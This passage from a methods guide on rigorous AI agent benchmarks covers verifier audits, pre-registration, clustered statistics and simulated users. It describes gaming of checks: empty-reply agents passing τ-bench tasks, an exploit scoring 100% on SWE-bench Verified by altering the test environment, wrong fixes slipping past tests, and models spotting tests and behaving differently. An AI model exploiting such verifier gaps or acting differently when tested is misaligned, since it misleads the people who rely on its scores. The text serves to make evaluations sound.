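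Wang and colleagues used outcomes to select their questions, but they fixed the selection rule in advance, and it did not depend on the scores of the models under test. The drawback is that an unclear question stays in the benchmark even if a reviewer spots it afterwards. The permission team could sort failures by cause while developing its items, then adopt rules like LoopArena's before the real comparison.

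### A procedure for the permission team

The team should first set aside some development items, for example two of its 12 scenario families. It can run agents on these items as often as it likes, read every transcript and fix any faults it finds, but it should leave these items out of the final results. It should set aside whole families because variants of one situation tend to share faults.

Before running any agent on the other items, the team writes down its rules for excluding items. One usable rule is to exclude an item if two readers who have seen only the item disagree about the correct action, because people can apply this rule to every item without seeing a score. "The item is confusing" is too vague, and "agents behave oddly on it" depends on the results.

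When someone later reports a fault in an item, the team should give the item to reviewers who know neither which agent failed nor how any agent scored. If reviewers need a transcript, the team has to remove the agent's name and any trace of the permission module. It should also mix the suspect items with others that nobody has questioned. Suppose reviewers find faults in nine of 15 suspect items and eight of 15 others (again invented numbers). Faults are then about as common in the unquestioned items, so the team needs to review the whole set.

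After confirming a fault, the team should search all the items for the same problem, make the same repair to every affected item, and rerun every agent on the changed items. The team records each change in a log, along with the change requests it turned down. A few invented entries show what the log might contain.

| Proposed change | Reason | Were results known? | Decision | Module's advantage, before and after |
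|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename folders that share a name | The manager's request fits two folders | No | Renamed them in 8 items | No runs yet |
| Reword "hold off for now" | Blind reviewers disagreed about the correct action | Yes | Reworded all 14 items with the phrase | 50 points, then 47 |
| Drop items with forwarded messages | A developer found them unfair | Yes | Refused, because blind reviewers agreed on the answers | 47 points, no change |

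The log should also give every agent's result on each excluded item. For the two equal agents, these results would have exposed the problem immediately, since the second agent had solved all 15 dropped items and the first had solved none. If the team had picked 15 of the 120 items at random, the chance of such a pattern would be less than one in a billion. Readers could also put the 15 items back and confirm that the gap disappears.

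The team then declares and records a freeze, after which the items, verifier and analysis can change only in a new version. If it later finds a serious fault, it can publish a second version and report the results for both. This is more flexible than LoopArena's rule, and readers can still see how the correction changed the comparison.

### File hashes and withheld items

The team can show that nothing changed after the freeze by publishing a hash of its files, which is a short string computed from their contents. With a common method called SHA-256, changing a single comma produces a different hash, and nobody has published a way to make two different files with the same hash. The team can post the hash without revealing the items. When the team releases the files, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

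A matching hash proves that the released file is identical to the one the team hashed. If the hash was published somewhere with a date the team could not alter, such as a public archive, the match also proves that the file existed by then. But the team could still have run its agents on the items and dropped the inconvenient ones before hashing the file, or reported scores that came from a different file. It could also have posted hashes of several versions and later revealed only the most favourable, so it should announce in advance which hash counts. A hash of the items alone would not reveal changes to the verifier, the simulated mailbox or the agents' instructions, so the team should freeze and hash those files too.

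Withheld items can fill some of these gaps if an outside group controls them. The group writes a second set of items from the construct, keeps it on its own computers, runs the finished agents there and returns only the total scores. The permission team then can't pick out the items its module failed and drop them, because it never learns which ones they were.

This protection weakens with use. A team that submits 20 versions and reports only the best reintroduces the winner's curse, so the owners should limit the number of submissions and publish every result. Transcripts can also reveal the items, and if an agent runs on a commercial model, the items pass through the provider's servers. The owners therefore need to check what the provider may keep or use for training, and replace the items from time to time.

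## Auditing the verifier

The permission team should look for mistakes in its verifier before the freeze, because the freeze will preserve them. The verifier may accept a wrong result (a false pass) or reject a right one (a false fail). For example, the folder check gives a false pass to an agent that ignores the withdrawal and deletes every file in the folder, because the empty folder remains.

### Two conditions for a valid score

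Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions. Task validity requires that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity requires that a pass means the agent succeeded. The folder check violates outcome validity when it accepts an emptied folder. The team's original 120 items violate task validity because an agent that never deletes anything passes them all.

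Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

One of the ten was τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The verifier passed these runs if the booking database stayed the same. An agent that sent only empty replies therefore scored 38%, while an agent running GPT-4o scored 35%.

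In SWE-bench Verified, another of the ten, agents try to fix 500 reported problems in real software, and a fix counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. Before the benchmark's release, 93 developers screened 1,699 candidate tasks, and the screening removed more than two-thirds of them. Even so, wrong fixes passed the tests for 26 of the 500 tasks, and 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were incorrect as a result.

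Expert screening and later repairs evidently leave many verifier defects in place. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *Veritas* that τ-bench went through outside audits and repairs. But when they tested 146 tasks from its successor, τ²-bench, an agent that did nothing still got full marks on 23 of them. They also cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified without solving any task, because the verifier accepted test results from an environment the agent could alter. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite an automated attacker that got a fix known to be wrong accepted on 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried.

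A simple way to test whether a task is valid is to remove the information an agent should need. *FactoryBench* (2026), which asks models about sensor readings from factory robots, replaces the readings with noise to find questions that models can answer from the wording alone. The base versions of the permission items serve the same purpose because they omit the withdrawal message.

### Test runs with known answers

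The most direct way to test a verifier is to give it runs whose correct verdict the team already knows. Zhang and colleagues built Veritas, a system that writes verifiers automatically. They needed official verdicts they could trust to judge its output, so they first audited the official verifiers.

They started from each task's reference solution, which has to pass, and a run that does nothing, which has to fail. On τ²-bench they then removed one step from the reference solution or changed one value slightly, which should make it fail. They also added something harmless, such as an extra look-up, which should still pass. To test whether these runs were sufficient, they deleted one check at a time from the verifier and confirmed that at least one run then got the wrong verdict. Whenever a verdict differed from the expected one, a person decided whether the run or the verifier was at fault.

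The permission team can do the same in an afternoon. In the invented runs below, the verifier checks for the folder under its original name. A run passes if the folder remains after a withdrawal, or if it is gone when no message arrived.

| Invented test run | Message | Right verdict | Folder check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves everything alone | Withdrawal | Pass | Pass |
| Keeps the folder but deletes its files | Withdrawal | Fail | Pass |
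| Keeps the folder but deletes another one | Withdrawal | Fail | Pass |
| Does nothing | None | Fail | Fail |
| Renames the folder | None | Fail | Pass |
| Deletes the files first, then the folder | None | Pass | Pass |

Three of the six runs are false passes. The last run uses a valid alternative to deleting the folder in one go. It passes here, but it would fail a verifier that checks for one particular delete command.

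On τ²-bench, the official verifier judged every test run correctly in 89 of the 146 tasks. In another 33, it rejected the do-nothing run but accepted at least one near-miss. In the remaining 24, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, so the database comparison cannot distinguish it from doing nothing.

Zhang and colleagues found similar problems in two other benchmarks. Agents' Last Exam has a separate checking program for each task, and in 27 of the 82 tasks they audited, the program accepted a wrong candidate or rejected a correct one. One program compared totals without checking the individual records behind them. DeepSWE has hand-written checks that are supposed to accept any working implementation. The researchers removed one block of changes at a time from DeepSWE's reference fixes, and on 36 of 106 tasks at least one incomplete fix still got full marks.

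These figures count tasks in which a deliberate search found at least one defect. They do not measure how often the verifiers misjudge ordinary runs, since agents may rarely make the mistake that a verifier misses. The search was also incomplete. For Agents' Last Exam, one model read the checking programs and reported 723 suspected defects, of which 158 survived a second model's attempts to refute them. The researchers built runs to test 70 findings. These runs confirmed 36, refuted 2 and gave no clear result for the other 32. In DeepSWE, some of the missing blocks may have been unnecessary for the task, so a person should check each one before calling the verdict wrong.

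Teams that have a model write the verifier should take particular care to check that the verifier accepts the reference solution. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the verifiers that Veritas wrote rejected the do-nothing run in 97% of tasks but accepted the reference solution in only 45%.

The reference solution is also worth rerunning before each later comparison. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 browser tasks had broken because the websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

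### Correct work that fails

Researchers easily overlook false fails because a failed run looks like an ordinary mistake by the agent. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports 28 verifier defects in its benchmark, where agents revive old software or write engines such as circuit simulators from a specification. Of these defects, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case.

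Four of the defects were accuracy thresholds that the method prescribed by the specification could not meet. Liu and colleagues found them by solving every case with that method and recording the error. The usual check, running the reference program through the verifier, had not revealed the problem because the expected answers and the grading formulas can share the same assumptions.

Identical failures by several agents revealed other defects. Three models produced the same currency figures, which contradicted the reference because it included a scale factor missing from the specification. Such agreement is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the reference wrong. In another case, four agents agreed on an area that differed from the reference, but the reference was right. The verifier was measuring areas by a different convention.

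If the expected answers come from a reference program, testing that program against them only compares it with itself. Liu and colleagues recommend adding a case worked out by hand from the specification. For "delete the folder by Friday", the permission team should ask someone who has not seen the answer key to write the correct run, because a run written by the team would only repeat the interpretation already in the key.

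Liu and colleagues found mostly false fails, while Zhang and colleagues found official verifiers mostly too lenient. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues investigated many disappointing results, while the Veritas audit relied heavily on deliberately damaged solutions. The type of verifier also matters. According to Gupta and Joshi, programs that compare an answer with a reference err mostly by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form, while software tests tend to accept incomplete work. In one audit they cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct.

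### Unrequested changes

An agent can do everything the user asked and also change something it should have left alone. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested whether two benchmarks detect this. Abrich took a correct run, added one error, confirmed from the stored data that the error had taken effect, and then ran the verifier.

AppWorld simulates everyday apps. In one task, the agent has to request money from each coworker who has not paid for a work dinner. Abrich repeated the last request, so one coworker received it twice, and the run still passed because the verifier checked that each expected request existed but did not count the requests. Across 48 tasks, repeating the final action led to six confirmed false passes, all from two groups of closely related tasks. Another 33 runs also passed, but Abrich could not confirm that the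 repeated action had caused any additional change in them.

WorkArena tests agents on office forms. When its verifier ran only once, after the form was submitted, it passed all 36 valid runs in which the agent had filled in a field it wasn't asked to. By contrast, the two verifiers rejected 252 of 261 runs with missing or wrong values, and the other nine were harmless because the form already contained the right value. The verifiers were good at checking that the requested change had been made, but they often missed additional changes.

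Abrich chose the errors after reading the verifiers' code, so this contrast partly reflects where Abrich looked. Another 48 planned WorkArena comparisons gave no usable result. Agents do make such mistakes on their own. In 29 of 249 earlier AppWorld runs that created a payment request, the agent repeated the same call, and at least six of these runs ended with two identical requests. All 29 runs failed, so the duplicates did not inflate the agents' scores.

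The general remedy is to compare everything in the environment before and after the run, and allow only the expected changes. The permission team would compare all files, sent messages and sharing settings, but ignore details such as the time of the last login. Some changes still need judgement, such as a polite note from the agent telling the manager that it has left the folder alone. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to examine each run separately for unrequested effects, because a list of criteria written in advance cannot cover every way a task might go wrong.

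### Scores for format instead of truth

Some verifiers hardly check the result. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) audits its own benchmark, in which agents collect trade records from a data service that sometimes returns errors and duplicates. The original scorer compared the number of submitted records with the number the agent had reported and gave credit for logging a retry, but it never compared the records with the true ones. A set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set, and an empty submission with its reporting and logging in order scored 0.648.

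The harness caused a second problem. It retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the records, leaving the model few decisions that mattered. On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The researchers call the two problems together a double measurement confound, and they tested the effect of repairing either one or both. They ran each of seven models five times on one task under each harness.

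| Who handles errors and duplicates | Original scorer | Comparison with true records |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 0.987 for every model | 1.000 for every model |
| Model | 0.000 to 0.948 | 0.000 to 1.000 |

If only the scorer is repaired, all the models still tie because the harness does the task for them. Repairing only the harness separates the models but gives misleading scores. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.523 despite submitting only wrong records, while GPT-5 submitted perfect ones and scored 0.768. Even with both repaired, the test does not measure good judgement alone, because weaker models also struggled to write out and submit the full list of records. The permission module is also part of the harness, so blocked deletions are not evidence that the model itself respects permission.

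The scorer also affected one of the researchers' experiments. They had predicted that growing disruption would harm agents more than constant disruption with the same average. Under the original scorer, GPT-5's results supported this by a small margin of 0.011. The effect disappeared when they compared the same submissions with the true records.

Liu and colleagues made a similar mistake with one of their engines. Their verifier relied on a quality measure that the submitted program reported about itself, and a program that skipped the required calculation got full marks. They withdrew an earlier claim that passing showed the agents had written genuine solvers. A verifier should calculate quantities from the agent's actual output whenever it can.

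### Blind review of passes and fails

Runs with known answers can only reveal errors the team thought of. To find others, people need to read a random sample of real runs. The sample should include passes as well as fails, because correcting wrong fails can only raise scores. Abrich cites a review of 150 fail verdicts from five computer-use benchmarks, in which 15.3% were wrong. The review did not examine passes, so it doesn't show how many of those were wrong.

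The permission team should draw separate random samples of passes and fails for each agent. Two reviewers should then judge each run independently from the task, the transcript and the final state of the drive, without knowing which agent produced the run or what the verifier decided. They should write down what counts as success before they open the transcript. Rosset and colleagues recommend this order for model judges, which otherwise tend to tailor the criteria to what the agent did.

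Model judges can reduce the work but need an audit of their own. Two earlier judges of web agents passed at least 45% and 22% of the runs that people had labelled as failures. Rosset and colleagues reduced this to between 1% and 8% with a more elaborate judge, which agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Judges can also be inconsistent. In the Veritas audit, Zhang and colleagues gave one benchmark's judge identical input twice, and its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks. Adding judges helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading models are worth about two independent votes.

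High agreement between human reviewers can be misleading too. In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well models write test questions, two people checked 146 of these questions for fatal flaws. They agreed on 97.3% of them, yet Krippendorff's α, a standard measure of reliability, was only 0.32, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Both figures are correct. The reviewers agreed on 142 questions and disagreed on four. At least one of them saw a fatal flaw in five questions, so they must have agreed on a flaw only once. In total, just six of their 292 judgements were "flawed". If one picks two of these judgements at random, the chance that they differ is

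2 × 6 × 286 / (292 × 291) = 4.04%.

The reviewers differed on 4 of 146 questions, or 2.74%. Because flaws were so rare, random judgements in the same proportions would have differed on only 4.04%. Krippendorff's α is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so here it is 1 − 2.74/4.04 = 0.32.

The high agreement shows that both reviewers considered nearly all the questions sound, but it is weak evidence that they recognise the same flaws. The α of 0.32 is hardly more informative, because it rests on so few cases. It would have been 0.56 if both reviewers had flagged one of the four disputed questions, and about zero if one reviewer had missed the flaw they agreed on. A better test would include many more suspect questions, and the report should give the counts next to any coefficient.

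### Repairing and rescoring

After each repair, the team should rerun the verifier on all its test runs, since a stricter check may reject valid alternatives. Abrich added a count of new records to the two faulty AppWorld checks. The new versions rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs, along with 13 earlier agent runs that the original checks had passed. In one of those 13, the agent had also started playing music without being asked, and neither version detected it, which shows that a repair for one side effect can miss another.

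The team then has to rescore every run of every agent, including runs nobody has complained about. It can only do this if it saved the final state of each environment and not just the verdicts. Liu and colleagues rescore the existing runs if the instructions stay the same, but run the agents again if the repair added information to them. For example, if the permission team clarifies that "by Friday" is an expiry date, the old runs came from a different task, so rescoring them would be unfair.

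### Correcting scores for the remaining errors

Some errors will survive the audit, and they can make two equally good agents score differently. In a hypothetical case, two agents each attempt the 120 items ten times, and each truly succeeds in 600 of its 1,200 runs. The verifier passes 95% of correct runs for both. But the first agent often empties a folder without removing it, so the verifier passes 20% of its wrong runs, compared with 5% of the second agent's.

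| Invented agent | Correct runs that pass | Wrong runs that pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 570 of 600 | 120 of 600 | 690 of 1,200 (57.5%) |
| Second | 570 of 600 | 30 of 600 | 600 of 1,200 (50%) |

In general, if *t* is the true success rate, *c* the share of correct runs that pass and *f* the share of wrong runs that pass, then

observed rate = *t* × *c* + (1 − *t*) × *f*.

Solving for the true rate gives

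*t* = (observed rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

This is (57.5 − 20) / (95 − 20) = 50% for the first agent and (50 − 5) / (95 − 5) = 50% for the second.

If both agents had the same error rates, the observed gap would be the true gap multiplied by *c* − *f*. With the first agent's rates, a true lead of 10 points would shrink to 7.5. The better agent would still be ahead as long as *c* is larger than *f*. The ranking becomes unreliable when the error rates differ between agents, so estimating one false-pass rate for both is a mistake. Correcting both scores with the average rate of 12.5% would give 54.5% and 45.5%, which widens the false gap from 7.5 points to 9.1.

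The test runs with known answers cannot supply *c* and *f*, because the team chose them to expose defects and not to represent what agents usually do. The blind review can correct the score, but it measures something slightly different. A sample of passes shows what share of passes is correct, which is not the same as the share of correct runs that pass. For the first agent, 570 of 690 passes (82.6%) and 30 of 510 fails (5.9%) are correct. The team can combine these directly:

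57.5% × 82.6% + 42.5% × 5.9% = 50%.

Estimates from a sample are less exact. If reviewers read 100 passes and 100 fails for each agent and made no mistakes, the corrected difference between the agents would still have a margin of error of about 5.6 points either way, just enough to cast doubt on the 7.5-point lead. This calculation treats the runs as independent, but a verifier that misjudges one variant of a situation will often misjudge the others too, so the real margin would be wider.

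## Counting how many independent tests the items provide

Agents, like verifiers, tend to repeat a mistake across variants of the same situation. Suppose that in one of the permission team's 12 families, the manager withdraws permission by forwarding a lawyer's email. An agent that ignores forwarded emails will delete the folder in all ten variants, whatever the folder's name and however the lawyer phrases the request. All ten failures come from one weakness. If the team had written a different situation for that family, all ten runs might have succeeded, which would have raised the agent's score on the 120 items by 8.3 percentage points.

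### Runs, variants, families and authors

A team can repeat a test at several levels, and each kind of repetition supports a different claim.

| What changes | In the permission example | Claim that the repetition supports |
|---|---|---|
| Only the run | The agent tries the same item again | How reliably the agent handles this exact item |
| The variant | The folder and the manager have new names | Whether superficial details affect the result |
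| The family | Permission lapses in a different way | Whether the result holds across situations of the kind this team writes |
| The item's author | An outside team writes the situations | Whether the result depends on who wrote the test |

A million runs of the 120 items would measure the agent's success on those items almost perfectly but provide no information about a 13th family. Adding more families from the same team would not show whether the result depends on who wrote the items. In Landy and colleagues' experiment, different teams' materials gave opposite results.

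Repeated runs of the same task have the same outcome more often than independent runs would. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI agents, typically has each model attempt a task eight times. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same outcome in every run, against about 60% predicted for independent runs. Runs launched together may also share a technical fault, so spreading them over several batches helps.

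Researchers often measure this agreement with the intraclass correlation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes it as the share of variance that comes from differences between tasks, with the rest coming from the agent's inconsistency on the same task. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workspaces, the correlation was 0.48.

### The design effect

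The same kind of correlation exists between variants. Call it *r*. It is 0 if the variants in a family are independent and 1 if they always have the same result. If each result has variance *s*², the average of *m* variants has variance

(1/*m*²) × [*m* *s*² + *m*(*m* − 1) *r* *s*²] = (*s*²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1) *r*].

The first term in the brackets on the left is the sum of the variances of the *m* results, and the second is the sum of the covariances between them. The second term would be zero if the variants were independent, so the correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. This factor is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective number of independent items.

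The permission team has ten variants per family. If *r* is 0.6 (an invented value), the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, and the 120 items are equivalent to 120/6.4 = 18.75 independent ones. At a 50% success rate, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the score) rises from √(0.25/120) = 4.6 percentage points to √(0.25/18.75) = 11.5. If *r* is 1, the team effectively has 12 items and a standard error of 14.4 points.

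The next table keeps *r* at 0.6 and the success rate at 50%, and changes only the numbers of families and variants.

| Families × variants | Items | Effective number | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 2 | 24 | 15 | 12.9 points |
| 12 × 10 | 120 | 18.75 | 11.5 points |
| 12 × 100 | 1,200 | 19.9 | 11.2 points |
| 24 × 5 | 120 | 35.3 | 8.4 points |
| 60 × 2 | 120 | 75 | 5.8 points |

Two variants per family already give as much information as 15 independent items, and a hundred give only as much as about 20. Spreading the same 120 items over 60 families would give four times as much information as the original design. Families take more work to write than variants, especially if a model does the rewording, which is probably why benchmarks often have few families and many variants.

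The formula assumes that all families have the same size and the same correlation. A clustered standard error doesn't need this assumption, because it uses the results to estimate how much the items in each family vary together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for reading tests with several questions about one passage, and for tests that translate one question into many languages. When a benchmark has no family labels, researchers can look for near-duplicates by comparing the wording of its items, as *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) does. However, similar wording doesn't guarantee that two items test the same thing.

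### Clark's argument about test materials

Psychologists had this problem in experiments that used words. A researcher might compare how quickly 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs. A standard analysis would check whether the difference is likely to reappear with 50 new people, but not whether it is likely to reappear with new words. If the chosen nouns happened to be easy, nearly everyone would read them faster, and testing more people would only make the misleading result look more certain.

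Herbert H. Clark called this mistake "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in a 1973 paper of that name. *On the use of multilevel modeling* (2007) explains that the words in an experiment may be only a subset of those the researcher could have used. A claim about nouns and verbs in general therefore has to hold for new words as well as new people.

Clark's remedy combines two analyses. One averages over the words to get a score for each person, and the other averages over the people to get a score for each word. Each produces an F statistic, which compares the difference between conditions with the variation expected by chance. The combined statistic is

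min F′ = (F₁ × F₂) / (F₁ + F₂).

Min F′ is always smaller than both F₁ and F₂, so strong evidence across people cannot make up for weak evidence across words. For example, if F₁ (across people) is 20 and F₂ (across words) is 2, min F′ is about 1.8.

Forster and Dickinson tested the argument with simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, an analysis by people alone or by words alone gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. They also found that Clark's remedy was too cautious when the words differed little from one another.

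Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999) gave the main reply to Clark in *How to deal with "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*. They argued that an analysis by participant can be enough if the experimenter has controlled the differences between words, for instance by using each word in every condition. This partly applies to agents, because both of the permission team's agents attempt the same 120 items and neither gets an easier set. But the module reduced wrongful deletions by 85 points on date items and by only 15 on message items. Using the same items for both agents does not remove that variation, and a team that had written only date families would have reported a much larger benefit. Clark's objection therefore still holds for any claim that goes beyond the tested items.

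Later researchers mostly replaced his formula with a more flexible method. *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008) introduced models that estimate the variation among people and among items in one analysis. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to language models and derives two special cases: paired tests and, under certain conditions, clustered standard errors. Using this approach, the permission team would treat its families as a sample but its two agents as fixed, because it wants to compare those two in particular. A claim about office agents in general would require a sample of agents too.

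### Resampling families and pairing agents

A simple way to calculate an interval is the bootstrap, which simulates repeating the study by drawing new samples from the existing data. The permission team draws 12 families from its 12 with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. For each family drawn, the team includes all the variants and runs, with the results of both agents. It then calculates the module's advantage in the new set and repeats the process 10,000 times. The interval is the range spanned by the middle 95% of these results.

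METR's suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families. After drawing families, METR also draws tasks within each family and then draws attempts within each task. It gives tasks from large families less weight, so that a family of 20 similar tasks doesn't dominate the result.

Keeping both agents' results together matters because hard families are usually hard for both. Suppose each agent's score has a standard error of 11.5 points, and the two agents' scores correlate at 0.8 across families. The standard error of the difference is 16.3 points if the scores are treated as unrelated, but √(2 × 11.5² × (1 − 0.8)) = 7.3 points if they are paired. A 20-point lead is then 2.7 standard errors instead of 1.2.

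Twelve families are too few for the bootstrap to be fully reliable. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50 groups for clustered standard errors. It warns that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to give 5% false positives give 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that includes the groups.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) uses a simpler method that suits a small number of groups. Chen ran four agents 1,080 times each, but on only 30 tasks. To compare two agents, Chen averaged the difference between them on each task, then calculated a confidence interval from the 30 averages using the t distribution, which allows for small samples. One agent led another by 8.8 points, plus or minus 6.8. Treating all the runs as independent would have given a margin of about 3.9 points.

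The permission team can do this with its 12 families. If each family matched the average for its kind of lapse, the module's advantage would be 15 points in six families and 85 in the other six. The mean is 50 points, with a standard error of 10.6 and a 95% interval from 27 to 73. Treating the 120 items as independent would give an interval of roughly 41 to 59, assuming the module never caused a deletion. The module clearly helps on either calculation, but the wider interval better reflects how much the advantage might change with 12 other families. That interval still assumes the equal split between message and date families arose by chance. If the team planned the split, it should resample the two kinds separately and report both advantages, because a single average hides the difference between them, which is the most important one in the data.

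### A study in which clustering changed the conclusion

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built a controller that decides when an agent should ask the user, look something up or act. They trained and tested it on 82 families of simulated tasks, dividing the families into training and test sets in many different ways. Over 22 of these divisions, the controller raised the agent's score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard error was 0.008, and the score rose in 20 of the 22 divisions, which looks like strong evidence.

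But every division reused the same 82 families, so the small standard error showed only that the result depended little on which of them were in the test set. When Liu and colleagues resampled whole families, the average gain was 0.030, with a 95% interval from −0.019 to 0.080, so the data were compatible with no benefit on new families. Three other rules for limiting the controller's interventions had also appeared to help, but they lowered the score when each family counted equally. Families with many tasks had probably produced much of those rules' apparent gain.

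Some conclusions held after resampling by family. The controller beat decision rules adapted from two earlier systems by 0.151 and 0.144, and both intervals stayed well above zero. These comparisons cover only the adapted rules, not the complete systems.

Liu and colleagues also tested the controller on 89 new families. In an offline test of how well it chose among actions with known outcomes, its small advantage over the best fixed choice fell from 0.009 to zero. The family-based interval for the original advantage had already included zero, although the ordinary standard error had made the advantage look reliable. Complete runs on the new families still showed average gains with all three models tested. The largest gain was 0.058, but its interval also included zero, and the abstract reports the gain without the interval.

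### Situations nobody wrote

Resampling treats the existing families as a random sample from a larger population. The permission team instead wrote its families from a list of ways permission can lapse, so its interval can at best describe what might happen if the same team wrote 12 more families in the same way. A reopened project is not on the list, so it cannot appear in any of the 10,000 samples. In the earlier invented example, the agent with the module wrongly deleted 5% of folders on the team's items and 70% on those an outsider added. Any method would have given a fairly narrow interval around 5%, because the module did about equally well on both kinds of lapse in the team's test.

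METR's much larger suite has the same limitation. METR (2026) acknowledges that the population its tasks come from is not well defined, and that a test may omit the kind of task that an agent would fail in actual use.

A team that chose its situations deliberately can report counts to avoid implying that they are a random sample. For example, the permission team could write, "The module reduced wrongful deletions in 11 of our 12 families, by one to nine items out of ten, and made no difference in the other." It should list the families so readers can judge which resemble their own office. A family-based interval is still useful as a minimum requirement, because an advantage that might vanish with a different set of similar families only weakly supports a general claim.

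The team should also check whether the result depends on any single family by leaving out one family at a time. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) relies mainly on checks of this kind because it has only five datasets, and warns that its narrow intervals do not mean it has a large sample. Even in a large suite, a few tasks can change the result. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 12 hours, but that task length fell to about seven hours when METR excluded the 15% of tasks that are public. The drop was mainly due to the model's high scores on a group of five tasks.

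Readers can repeat such checks only if they have the individual results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should publish those results by default, along with the items and test conditions. For the permission benchmark, each result should also list the item's family and author, because otherwise readers may count the 120 items as 120 independent tests.

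## Finding where the test setting differs from real use

Every family the permission team writes is set in the same small, tidy mailbox. A company that wants to install the module needs to know how that mailbox differs from its own. The team needs a list of specific differences and some evidence about which ones could change the result. Calling the test unrealistic doesn't help, since every test differs from real use in countless ways, most of them harmless.

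### Five lines of comparison

The team first names one intended setting, for example an engineering firm with 200 employees (again invented). It then collects whatever the firm can share, such as a sample of past deletion requests, and compares the test with the firm on five points.

| Line | Measurement | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Sort a sample of real requests into the benchmark's families and count those that fit none | Each item is believable, but the mix is wrong or common cases are missing |
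| Users | Let people and simulated users do the same tasks with the same agent, then compare their messages and the agent's success | The simulated user is too patient and volunteers too much |
| Tools and environment | Count files, messages, links and error messages in both settings, and run matched tasks in both | The test world is smaller and cleaner |
| Consequences | List what each mistake would cost and whether anyone could undo it, then vary the stated stakes in matched items | The team resets the environment after every run, so no mistake matters |
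| Signs of a test | Ask the model to tell test transcripts from real ones, and count how often it mentions a test unprompted | The model recognises the test and behaves differently |

For each difference, the team writes down how it might affect the result and, where possible, reruns the test with only that feature changed. For example, it can rerun the items in a mailbox as large as the firm's. If most of the module's benefit disappears, the claim has to state the mailbox size.

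Consequences are the hardest of the five to reproduce, because nobody loses anything in the test, even if the same folder at the firm might hold the only copy of a contract. The team can at least write two versions of an item, one in which the drive keeps deleted files for a month and one in which deletion is permanent, and check whether the agent takes more care in the second. The team won't be able to test every difference, and those it can't test belong in the paper as limits on the claim.

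### Simulated users compared with people

In the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues replaced it with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the benchmark's retail tasks. According to Caban's (2026) summary in *Measurement Without Validity*, the agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Two papers that use different models to play the customer could therefore report different scores for the same agent.

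Simulated customers also made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. These errors can cancel out in an average, so a benchmark may get the overall success rate about right and still mislead a company whose cases are mostly hard. Caban adds that the agent succeeded less often, and the simulation was less accurate, for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English.

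In March 2026, Zhou, Sun and colleagues published a larger comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants read what a customer wanted, played that customer in a chat with an agent running GPT-5.2, and then rated the agent. They covered 165 airline and retail tasks, with three conversations per task. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

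The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, and its highest success rate with any of them was 77.8%. People were terser, with three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. They also gave information more slowly. One person returning an air purifier needed eight turns because they supplied details only when asked, while GPT-4o finished the same task in three polite turns.

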